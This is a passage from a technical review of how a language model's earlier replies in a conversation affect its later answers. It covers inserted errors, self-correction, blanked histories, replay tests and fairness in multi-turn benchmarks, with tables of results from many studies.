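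Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, where the model's answer from each round became the draft in the next round's user message. Its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate with more answers.

### Does it matter whose errors they are?

The message list doesn't record whether the model wrote a reply or someone inserted it, so authorship can affect later replies only through the text, its role label or any hidden reasoning that comes with it. For example, a model may make different kinds of errors from those that are inserted.

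As with KnowMT-Bench, a model's own errors cluster on subjects that are hard for it, which is also a problem for researchers who compare those errors with inserted ones.

#### Assistant errors and user errors

Nam and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same wrong answer. In one, the history showed the user asking the question and the assistant answering it wrongly, twice, before the user asked again. In the other, the user asked once and suggested the wrong answer. For the geometry questions, the wrong answer was usually the tested model's own most common mistake, so the error was realistic even though the researchers inserted it.

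They ran a similar test with controversial claims, asking the models to answer yes or no. The inserted answer was the opposite of the model's usual one, and the score is the percentage of answers that contradicted the model's usual view.

| Model | Geometry, correct: no error | Assistant error | User error | Opinions, reversed: nothing inserted | Assistant's view | User's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
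| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 17 | 18 | 2 | 21 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 79 | 69 | 4 | 40 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 38 | 41 | 4 | 23 | 9 |

Neither role was consistently worse on geometry. On opinions, all three models changed sides more often when the opposing view appeared as their own earlier answer, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4.1.

Three small open-weight models answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the error. Their average accuracy was 55% with no error in the context, 44% after one assistant error and 34% after five. One wrong suggestion from the user lowered it to 33%, about the same as five assistant errors.

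These comparisons change more than the role, because the user's error appears next to the question with the words "I think", while the assistant's error appears in a separate turn. For this reason, *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), which ran a similar pair of conditions, does not treat the difference as a measure of how much models trust users or assistants. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a Nemotron model lost 16 points of accuracy when a confident assistant message contained a wrong answer and 33 when a user insisted on it, though the insistence may explain part of that gap.

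*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the wording the same. In its test, a model that has answered correctly is then advised to choose a wrong answer. With no earlier turn in the context, 28% to 40% of correct answers ended up wrong. Replaying the model's own correct solution as its previous turn reduced the effect of a short piece of advice by 22.3 points, and presenting the identical text as another participant's solution reduced it by 22.2 points. A replayed solution also kept a wrong answer in place when the advice was right.

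Inserted answers can even make a model appear committed to an earlier opinion. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of related questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He set the first answer to "yes" or "no", and this one word shifted the models' second answers. In every model, at least 83% of the shift disappeared when he removed a single pattern from the model's internal activity. The effect does not depend on the models choosing the first answer, since Armstrong inserted it.

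#### Correcting an error

The role seems to matter more when a model has the chance to correct an error. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models correct an error more often when it comes from outside than when the same error appears in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for this "blind spot" in 14 open models without extended reasoning. On one set of arithmetic problems, models wrote nearly three times as many words such as "but" and "however", which often introduce a correction, after outside errors as after their own. This resembles the earlier finding that GPT-4 recognized most of its false claims in a new session.

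The "own" errors in that comparison were inserted too. *Self-Correction Bench* also tests errors that models really made, but only ones they had left uncorrected. The models' correction rate for these errors in their own output is therefore zero by construction, and the test can show only that they catch some of the same errors elsewhere.

*Pigeonholing* had three small models answer the same questions up to three times in a row, reading their own earlier attempts but receiving no feedback. Their accuracy rose with the number of attempts, and Qwen3-4B went from 43% to 54% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A related problem is that the score appears to count a question as solved once any attempt is right, in which case it can never fall. The rise is therefore no evidence that self-made errors are harmless. Nam and colleagues expect self-made errors to be worse, because the model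 both reads a wrong answer and finds the question hard, but they did not measure this.

Their training results give a better reason to keep the two kinds of error apart. A model can evidently become much better at withstanding inserted errors without becoming much better at correcting its own. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on conversations with inserted errors. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy after inserted assistant errors by 43% on average. When the models instead read their own earlier attempts, the advantage after three attempts was 2 points or less in five of six comparisons. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) ran a separate experiment and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

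Only one of these studies compares models that actually wrote a text with models that did not. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models wrote drafts and then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept a change that a check had confirmed as an improvement. Models that had not written the drafts were given the same choices. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the improvements and the others rejected 20.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The models showed no sign of defending their own work, although accepting a correction is easier than finding one's own mistake.

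To test *b* directly for self-made errors, a tester could take recorded conversations in which the model made a mistake, correct only that mistake, and compare how the model continues from the original and corrected versions. Both versions would contain the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions could not explain a difference in later errors.

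## What happens when the model's own replies are removed?

A gold history replaces a model's earlier replies with correct ones. A tester can instead delete those replies, or replace each with a neutral word, leaving the user's messages unchanged. A higher score then means that the model's own replies were hurting its performance overall, while a lower score means that they contained something it needed.

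### One instruction in several pieces

Many of these experiments build on a method that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one math problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds at most one fact.

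A language model plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next after each reply and wording it to suit the conversation. The tested model writes all the replies, so this is a self-generated history with a reactive user. The tasks are solving math problems, writing code and database queries, calling software functions, describing tables and summarizing documents.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the complete instruction, all its pieces listed in one message, and the pieces spread over several turns. Models scored 39% lower on average when the pieces were spread over several turns than when they received the complete instruction. With all the pieces in one message, they scored 95.1% as high as with the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

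Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They define *aptitude* as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its best result in ten attempts, and *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task in a good run, but their results varied far more between runs.

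Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that attempt in later turns. But the multi-turn version both splits the information into fragments and adds the model's own replies to the context, while the complete instruction does neither. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to the ambiguity of the fragments.

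A further test on four of the tasks helps distinguish between these explanations. After the multi-turn conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one last message. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Several turns, then all pieces repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
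| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The repetition helped, but the models still scored 18 and 14 points lower than when they received the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contains all the information, so the remaining gap must come from something in the earlier conversation, either the model's replies or the user's fragments.

### Deleting the replies from split problems

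Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 48 of the split math problems, once with the model's own earlier replies in the history and once with only the user's messages. Without the replies, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 69% to 90%, and that of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout's rose from 85% to 96%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

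When the history included its own earlier requests for more information, Mistral-7B tended to ask again at the last turn, even though the user had by then supplied everything. Şenol points out that deleting replies also shortens the input and changes the position of the messages, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole gain.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* calls the likely mechanism *self-anchored drift*. A model replies before it has all the facts, so its replies contain guesses. Those guesses stay in the history and pull the final answer toward them, even after the user supplies the facts that should replace them.

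To test this, the researchers replaced the earlier replies of Qwen3-8B with neutral placeholders. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next word of its answer with those it gave after the complete instruction:

Δ = D(own replies, complete instruction) − D(placeholders, complete instruction).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A positive Δ means that the model's own replies moved its predictions further from those it would make with the complete instruction. The placeholders brought the predictions closer.

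The same researchers trained the model to resist the drift. During training, it answered split math problems with its own earlier replies in its context, while a frozen copy was given the complete instruction. The training moved the model's next-word probabilities toward the copy's. Accuracy on split math problems rose from 66.0% to 82.5%, and accuracy on complete ones stayed at 90.3%. The average score on the five other kinds of task also rose, from 36.8 to 49.7, although the training used only math.

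This training closed about two thirds of the gap on math without removing any replies. The harm from a model's own replies therefore depends on how the model responds to them as well as on what they contain. The training also made the model less vulnerable to planted errors. When the complete problem came with a wrong solution in an assistant message, the original model's accuracy dropped to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%.

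### Questions about images and videos

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe things that aren't in them, an error called *hallucination*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*. GPT-4o generated questions about images for five models, which received either the conversation so far or only the current question.

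With the history, a hallucination score on a 100-point scale rose by 11.7 points, and the models mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the image, down 5.7 points. They tended to repeat and elaborate on their earlier claims instead of describing new details. Without the history, the hallucination rate stayed at 21–25% after the opening turns. With it, the rate climbed from about 26% to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation, then leveled off. Mild self-conditioning would produce a similar curve.

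However, the version without a history also leaves out the user's earlier questions. Some of those questions were about objects that were not in the image and could also have misled the models. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of video understanding by deleting the model's replies and keeping the user's messages. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

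### Real conversations

Problems split across turns are likely to make a model's replies look harmful, because the model has to respond before it knows the task. But ordinary users often ask a complete question before moving on to another. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) therefore used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges.

Three open-weight models and GPT-5.2 answered the user's messages with the full history and with several shortened ones. GPT-5 compared each pair of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Its verdicts on quality matched a human's in 74 of 80 checked comparisons.

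*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* compared full conversation histories with shortened ones. For three of the four models, keeping only the last exchange or replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers about as good as those with the full history, using roughly an eighth of the context. An earlier version of the abstract reported a reduction in context of up to ten times. Keeping all the user's messages but blanking out every reply matched the full history on quality for only one model. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, lowered quality substantially.

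Short histories often suffice because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages after the first as self-contained requests, such as a new programming question. For these, blanking out the replies made little difference. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often handle by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% were follow-ups without such feedback, such as a request to "reflect on your response", which makes no sense once the response is gone.

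For the full history in the main test, Huang and colleagues used the replies in the original logs. These came from commercial models such as GPT-4, so the history was prefilled, not written by the tested models as the paper's title suggests. The researchers also repeated the test with each model's own replies. Two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, had done slightly better with the logged replies than with blanks, but they did worse with their own replies than with blanks.

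A tester could therefore conclude that earlier replies help or hurt these two models, depending on who wrote the replies. This fits the gains from gold histories, since a small model's own replies are probably worse than GPT-4's. But the differences were small, and DeepSeek's result reversed when GPT-5 judged only the final answers, without the reasoning before them. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 gave better answers with the full history, regardless of who wrote it.

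Huang and colleagues also looked for *context pollution*, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one case, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting that was only right for UMAP when its earlier code was in the context, but wrote correct code when the earlier code was removed. A language model classified 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) as polluted, spread over 59 of 150 conversations.

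To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution, the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases. But this is weak evidence against an effect of length, because a model can't carry over a setting from code that isn't in the history. A long history could still make answers worse in other ways.

### A small average with large effects in both directions

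Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested on a larger scale whether removing a model's earlier replies does more good or harm. They ran the six tasks of Laban and colleagues with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They then took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer to the same user messages.

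Blanking out the models' replies raised the average score by .027, from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores had dropped by between .137 and .224 when the instruction came in pieces, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

The shorter input does not seem to explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply. Scores rose by .069 with the single word and .068 with the repeated word.

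The effect varied widely between tasks and models. Blanking out the replies raised scores on function calls by .223, and all five models improved. It lowered scores on code by .133, perhaps because the model can build on an earlier draft of a program. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average across the tasks, while the other four models gained.

Individual conversations also changed in both directions. Four of the tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, which gives 1,924 conversations to compare. Of the 595 that had failed, 303 now succeeded (50.9%). Of the 1,329 that had succeeded, 195 now failed (14.7%). If *q* is the share that succeeded at first, *r* the share of failures rescued and *k* the share of successes spoiled, the overall change is

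(1 − q) · r − q · k = 0.157 − 0.101 = 0.056.

The success rate thus rose by less than 6 percentage points, although more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. The effect also depends on the model's original success rate. With the same values of *r* and *k*, blanking out the model's replies would lower its success rate if that rate started above 78%.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model may answer differently when it regenerates its final reply. Li and colleagues checked for this in 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly. Blanking out the model's earlier replies raised the score by .358 more than regenerating the final reply with the history unchanged. The earlier replies clearly lowered the score in those conversations, but without the same check on the full set, nobody knows how many of the 498 changed outcomes would also have changed if the model had only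 regenerated its final reply.

The formula for gold histories can be adapted to show how harm and benefit cancel. As before, mistakes in a model's own history cost it *p* · *d* points on average. Let *g* be the number of points that error-free replies would add compared with blanks, for instance because they contain useful drafts or intermediate results. Then

V(blank) − J = p · d − g,

where V(blank) is the average score after blanked histories. A gain of 2.7 points could come from 3 points of harm and almost no benefit, or from 20 points of harm and 17.3 of benefit. In the second case, the model's replies matter a great deal, and a method that removed only the bad ones could gain far more than one that removed them all.

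*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) assumes that *p* · *d* is larger than *g* on average, and therefore that a model is more likely to be right when it reads only the user's messages. The results on function calls support this assumption, but those on code contradict it. Li and colleagues blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most edits changed nothing, but at least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations.

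### The blank is also an off-policy context

Blanking out a reply replaces it with "Acknowledged", a message that the researchers wrote and that the tested model would be unlikely to give in answer to a question about snowballs. A blanked history is therefore a prefilled, off-policy history, and V(blank) measures how well the model performs with it. The model might do worse because its own replies are missing, or because the conversation now looks strange.

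Blanking out the model's replies can also make the user's messages harder to understand. In the test by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user often reveals a fact because the model asked for it, and without the question, the answer lacks context. If every reply is replaced with the same single word, the model may also treat these replies as examples and keep its own answer short.

Huang and colleagues tried to make the placeholders less strange with a system message explaining that they stood for replies already given. They gave no such explanation for their unrelated filler text, and in one case GPT-5.2 apologized for "my earlier replies", which it described as "unrelated garbage text". Şenol used no placeholders, so the model saw several user messages in a row, which is also unusual.

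Results may differ partly because studies replace the model's replies in different ways. Şenol found large gains on the split math problems, while Li and colleagues found little change on math, but the two studies also tested different models. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), models had to notice when a user's requirements contradicted each other. Keeping the beginning and end of each earlier reply worked better than removing its content, and keeping the whole reply brought no further benefit.

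Text that replaces the model's own replies can also supply information they lacked. In a second experiment by Şenol, models had to track changing quantities, such as the stock in a warehouse, for 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current quantities raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points. The summary removed the models' mistakes, shortened the input and supplied the right figures, so this gain is more like the gain from a gold history than the effect of deleting replies.

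## What happens when the user's lines are fixed but the replies are new?

Li and colleagues blanked out the models' replies but left the user's messages unchanged. This isolates the effect of the assistant's side of the history. It also leaves out any effect that different replies might have had on what the user wrote next.

A replay keeps the tested model's own mistakes in the history and doesn't need a person or a simulator to play the user. But it has the same limitation, because each recorded user message was a response to some other reply. In the notation of the first section, a replay estimates J for a user who sends u₂ regardless of what a₁ contains.

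### Early tests with question-answering systems

Some of the most detailed measurements of this problem come from conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of questions about a short text. Two datasets from 2018, CoQA and QuAC, contain conversations in which one person asks and another answers. The standard tests gave each system a gold history, meaning the human answers to all earlier questions. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

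Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, replaced the gold answers in the conversation history with the system's own. On CoQA, the F1 of the SDNet system fell from 76.0 to 71.6. In one text, about a girl and her dog in the woods, SDNet wrongly answered "little" to a question about the dog. The next question was "How did he feel?" SDNet replied "was acting very interested", which describes the dog, when its history contained the correct earlier answer, but "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl, when it contained its own.

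In *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021) found a larger drop on QuAC. Two systems built on BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 63.4 to 53.5 and from 64.4 to 54.2. A plain BERT that never saw the history scored between 54 and 55, so the apparent benefit of reading the conversation disappeared.

Some of that benefit probably came from elimination. QuAC's answers are passages copied from the text, and they rarely overlap, so a system given the correct earlier answers can usually rule out those passages. When Siblini and colleagues falsely marked the correct answer as one that had already appeared, the first system's score fell to 41.7. They also warned that a wrong answer would change a real user's next question, which a fixed dataset can't reflect.

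### Questions that no longer fit

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared these automatic tests with conversations between people and four systems: a simple BERT baseline, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD. Crowd workers asked 8 to 12 questions about each text without seeing it, then read the text and marked the answers. Two more people checked each conversation. The study collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

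The team also examined 100 recorded QuAC conversations in which ExCorD, the best of the four systems, answered the recorded questions with its own earlier answers in the history. They judged 23% of the questions invalid.

In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. In one recorded conversation, the user asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, got the answer "Punch in the Face", and then asked "How did it fare?" The system being tested had said that it could not answer the first question, so its history contained no song for "it" to refer to.

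Another 39.1% were incoherent, for example because they mentioned something that had not come up. In one case, the recorded answer was that the preacher Billy Graham had caught mumps. The system's answer mentioned only that he had recuperated in Florida, but the next question was still whether he retired "after his mumps diagnosis".

In the remaining 16.9%, the correct answer had changed. In one example, a recorded user heard that Steve Di Giorgio had returned to the band Testament, then asked what followed "this change in crew". The system had instead reported that Greg Christian had left, so the question now referred to his departure, and a correct answer about that would count as wrong. Such questions made up about 4% of all questions.

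A correct reply can still invalidate the next question. Among the unresolved references, 37.0% followed a correct answer to an open question that differed from the recorded answer, and 13.6% followed an answer that lacked a detail the next question relied on. Another 39.8% followed a wrong answer, and 9.5% followed a mistaken "cannot answer". Many requests to chat models are also open questions, so better models will not eliminate the problem.

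### A different ranking

The table gives each system's score on all questions. The first four rows show F1 and the last shows the percentage of answers that people judged correct, so the last row can be compared with the others only by the order of the systems.

| Method | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Own history, recorded questions | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
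| Own history, names inserted | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Own history, standalone questions | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| Human questioners | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow beat BERT with a gold history but lost to it both with human questioners and in the replay, where each system's history contained its own answers. The replay therefore matched the human ranking of these two systems, but it was less accurate for the two best, HAM and ExCorD. People found those two equally good, while ExCorD's lead grew from 2.3 points with the gold history to 4.0 in the replay.

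GraphFlow fell because it often failed to recognize when a question had no answer in the text. It recognized 59% of these questions with a gold history but only 33% with its own. On answerable questions, it beat BERT under every method, including with human questioners (83.2% to 75.9%). The reversal therefore reflects one weakness that the gold history had partly hidden, and it doesn't show that GraphFlow is worse at following a conversation.

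The human results aren't a perfect standard either, because people asked the systems different questions. About a third of the questions they put to BERT, HAM and ExCorD had no answer in the text, compared with 20.6% of those they put to GraphFlow. Li and colleagues suggest that GraphFlow gave people more to follow up because it answered more readily, whether rightly or wrongly. In a replay, the share of unanswerable questions is 20.2% for every system. When the team compared pairs of systems text by text, every automatic method agreed with people less than 70% of the time about which system was better.

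### Rewriting the questions

Li and colleagues tried to repair the unresolved references. A program worked out what each "it" or "he" referred to, once with the gold history and once with the system's own. If the two results differed, the program replaced the pronoun with the name from the gold history. For example, "How did it fare?" would become "How did 'Punch in the Face' fare?"

The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. It correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it found, so it repaired about half of all the invalid questions. Some of its failed rewrites were ungrammatical, such as "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

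Rewriting the questions with unresolved references changed no system's score by more than 1.4 points and did not change the ranking. A large change was unlikely because only about a tenth of all questions had such references. For most pairs of systems, the rewritten questions brought the results closer to human judgments, but for two of the pairs that included GraphFlow, the original questions matched those judgments better.

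The team also tried replacing invalid questions with versions that people had written to make sense on their own. These changed the scores just as little and, in most cases, agreed with human judgments less often than the program's rewrites. The human-written versions were longer and sometimes added details that misled the systems.

Both repairs also restore some of the correct information from the gold history, although the system still reads its own earlier answers. If a system failed to name the song, for example, the next question gives it the title.

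### Recorded users and current models

The systems of 2021 could only copy a passage from a text. Chat models write longer and more varied replies, so there are more ways a recorded follow-up can fail to fit the reply before it.

Suppose the assistant in a recording of the Lisbon conversation gave museum prices in euros at turn 3, and the user objected at turn 4. In a replay, a model that correctly used dollars receives the same objection. It gets no credit for avoiding the mistake and has to respond to a false complaint. The objection also reminds every model of the instruction. If that reminder fully made up for a slip, the two invented models from the first section would score 90% and 85%, as they do with a gold history, and the model that slips six times as often would rank higher.

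*SWE-Together* (2026) tries to prevent such misfits in tests of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code for a user. Its simulated user follows a recorded session but steps in only when conditions taken from the recording are met. This user can choose when to send a message, but the content and order of the recorded messages still constrain it.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested whether such a user rewards an agent for avoiding trouble. They took 89 recorded sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, such as saving a code change too early. They then ran each session with one agent instructed to repeat those actions and another instructed to avoid them. The score was

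success × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where success is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the first request. An agent that needs fewer corrections scores higher. In a strict replay the two numbers are always equal, so this reward disappears.

The careful agent had a win rate of 55.6% with the script-bound user, which could be due to chance, and 66.3% with Kim and colleagues' own simulated user, which works from a list of what the real user wanted and under what conditions. When an agent departed from the recorded conversation, the script-bound user usually had no suitable message. In 96.1% of its runs, the script-bound user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in.

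Removing the user's script was not enough by itself. Two other simulated users, given the same list of goals but no recorded messages, gave the careful agent win rates of 55.1% and 50.6%. Kim and colleagues tested each win rate against chance but not against the others, so the advantage of their simulator over the script-bound one is less certain than the difference between those two simulators' win rates suggests.

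### One platform with three kinds of history

*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates routers, programs that choose a language model to answer each message. Its platform ranks routers in a track that is called static replay but uses prefilled histories. Nine models each answered every user message in 3,996 recorded conversations, with the recorded replies as the earlier context. When a router picks a model, the platform looks up the rating of that model's answer. In a second, live track, a simulated user reads the chosen model's reply, then writes the next question or ends the conversation.

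The paper's main experiments are replays in the usual sense, with user messages taken from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real chats, and each new reply added to the history. Only the assistant's side of this procedure is faithful to real deployment, although Xue and colleagues describe the procedure as faithful. If one model asks for clarification and another finishes the task at once, both receive the same recorded user message next. The second model gets no credit for saving a turn, and the router's cost includes answers that a real user might not have needed.

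Xue and colleagues don't report scores comparing the static and live tracks. On TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues found similar overall pass rates in a replay (35.0%) and with a reactive user (36.5%), but different conversations may have passed in each.

The routing data give a rough idea of how many messages might be at risk. Deleting all earlier turns lowered the rating of the answer by at least 3 points on a 10-point scale for 58.7% of the WildChat messages and 54.2% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of these messages probably depend only on the user's earlier messages, which a replay preserves, so the share that depends on a particular reply should be smaller.

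### Which lines survive a new reply

Whether a scripted message is safe depends on what it assumes about the reply before it. The messages below are invented.

| User's message | When it still works |
|---|---|
| "What would a day trip to Sintra cost?" | After any reply |
| "Put those prices in a table." | After any reply with several prices |
| "Is the second museum open on Mondays?" | If the reply lists museums, but the correct answer depends on their order |
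| "Yes, two adults and a child." | If the model asked who is traveling |
| "I asked for Canadian dollars." | If the model made the same mistake |

A user line can safely refer to the last reply if almost any reasonable reply would contain what it refers to. MT-Bench's request to rewrite the Hawaii blog post is safe because every model has just written one. The museum question is harder to grade because a fixed reference answer may be wrong for the new list, so the grader has to read the actual conversation. Corrections are the least safe because they make sense only if the model has failed in a specific way.

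Safe scripts can make conversations less realistic. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), the pre-written messages in MT-Bench and similar benchmarks lead to unnatural and shallow conversations. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which reviews systems that find insights in data tables, says that fixed sequences of user inputs sacrifice realism for replicability. Unrelated requests are the easiest to script, but they usually depend little on earlier replies, so replaying them may reveal little that a test with a prefilled history would not.

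Tests of a standing instruction are an important exception. Replay suits them well because the user's messages stay valid while the model's mistakes accumulate. In MT-Eval's recollection dialogues, no reply could invalidate the next question, yet the weaker models scored far lower with their own replies than with gold ones. The user's messages also stay valid in the running-total task, since each one only adds another word to the sum.

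For other conversations, a tester can fix the content of each user message and let a language model adapt the wording. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a manual check of 2,345 messages from a simulated user of this kind. Of the 2,317 messages meant to convey part of the task, 98.6% did so, and all 2,345 fit the reply before them.

Xu and colleagues used a similar method to build ComplexIF. A language model planned the user's messages in advance, then rewrote each one after seeing the reply, for example to point out that the assistant had missed the request. If the new version lost a number or quoted phrase from the user's constraints, the software sent the planned message instead. The model rewrote messages only while the conversations were being created, not during the test.

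Rewording the user's lines to fit the new replies can fix an unclear "it" or a clumsy transition, but the plan still determines what the user wants. If the reply at turn 2 already answers the question planned for turn 3, a user who follows the plan will ask it anyway.

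## Is it fair to give every model the same history?

When models write their own replies, each has a different conversation, even if the user's messages follow a plan. Bai and colleagues therefore gave every model the same gold history to make the test fair. *MultiVerse* (2025), which tests models on conversations about images, also uses a shared history by default.

If models A and B both reply after the same history *h*, their expected scores differ by V_A(*h*) − V_B(*h*). Both models have the same question and information, so this difference must come from the models. With self-generated histories, the difference is J_A − J_B, which also depends on what the user said to each model.

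A shared history may suit some models better than others, because its replies may resemble what one model would have written and be unlike anything another would write. It also keeps a model's earlier mistakes from affecting its later replies. That is how GraphFlow could beat BERT on a gold history but lose when each used a history it had generated, and why two hypothetical models with different long-run error rates tied at 5% on a clean history. Self-generated histories treat models equally in a different way, because every model starts from the same opening message and has to continue from whatever it wrote.

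### Whose failures and whose style?

The choice of conversations can favor some models. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues accept that MultiChallenge is biased against the six models whose failures determined which conversations it kept. The bias did not decide the ranking, since the open models they tested later still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six. They expect comparisons involving future models from the same six families to be fair, which seems optimistic because a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses.

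Style is harder to separate from ability. MultiVerse has 647 conversations of up to four turns. GPT-4o wrote the replies in the history, and reviewers removed conversations with a clearly wrong reply. GPT-4o also graded the answers of all 18 models, using a checklist and a reference answer. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. Models answer turn 1 with no history and turn 4 after three GPT-4o replies.

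| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.1 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.1 | 31.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest score of all 18 models at turn 1 but was fourth at turn 4, behind the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. Turn 4 had different kinds of questions, which may explain some of the drop. *MultiVerse* suggests that Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not benefit from the history because their style differs from GPT-4o's.

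This explanation doesn't fit easily with Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 44.64% drop, the largest of any model, when the models wrote their own histories. If GPT-4o's style were a handicap for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model should have done relatively well without it. The grading may be one reason for the drop. A model can learn what the reference answers look like from GPT-4o's replies, but not from its own. Some of the drop may therefore reflect distance from GPT-4o's style rather than worse answers.

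Bai and colleagues had tried to guard against models copying patterns, but it still appeared in their results. In three of their 13 tasks, the models' average scores rose from turn to turn, which the researchers call an "illusory improvement". They checked two of these tasks with ChatGLM3-6B, a small open-weight model. Its scores rose over the conversation when the history contained gold replies and gradually fell when it contained the model's own replies.

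### A reversal in role-play

In an additional experiment on RMTBench's role-play dialogues of more than 20 rounds, Xiang and colleagues replaced each tested model's earlier replies with ChatGPT-4o's, so every model had the same history. This raised the scores of five models by about 4 points on average, and the researchers concluded that testing with prefilled histories overestimates performance.

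If every model had gained 4 points, the comparison between them would be unaffected. Xiang and colleagues report seven separate scores for each model with the prefilled history, for qualities such as emotional expression and staying in character. The prefilled averages below are this report's own calculations from those scores.

| Model | English: own history | English: ChatGPT-4o's history | Chinese: own history | Chinese: ChatGPT-4o's history |
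|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 73.5 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 72.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |

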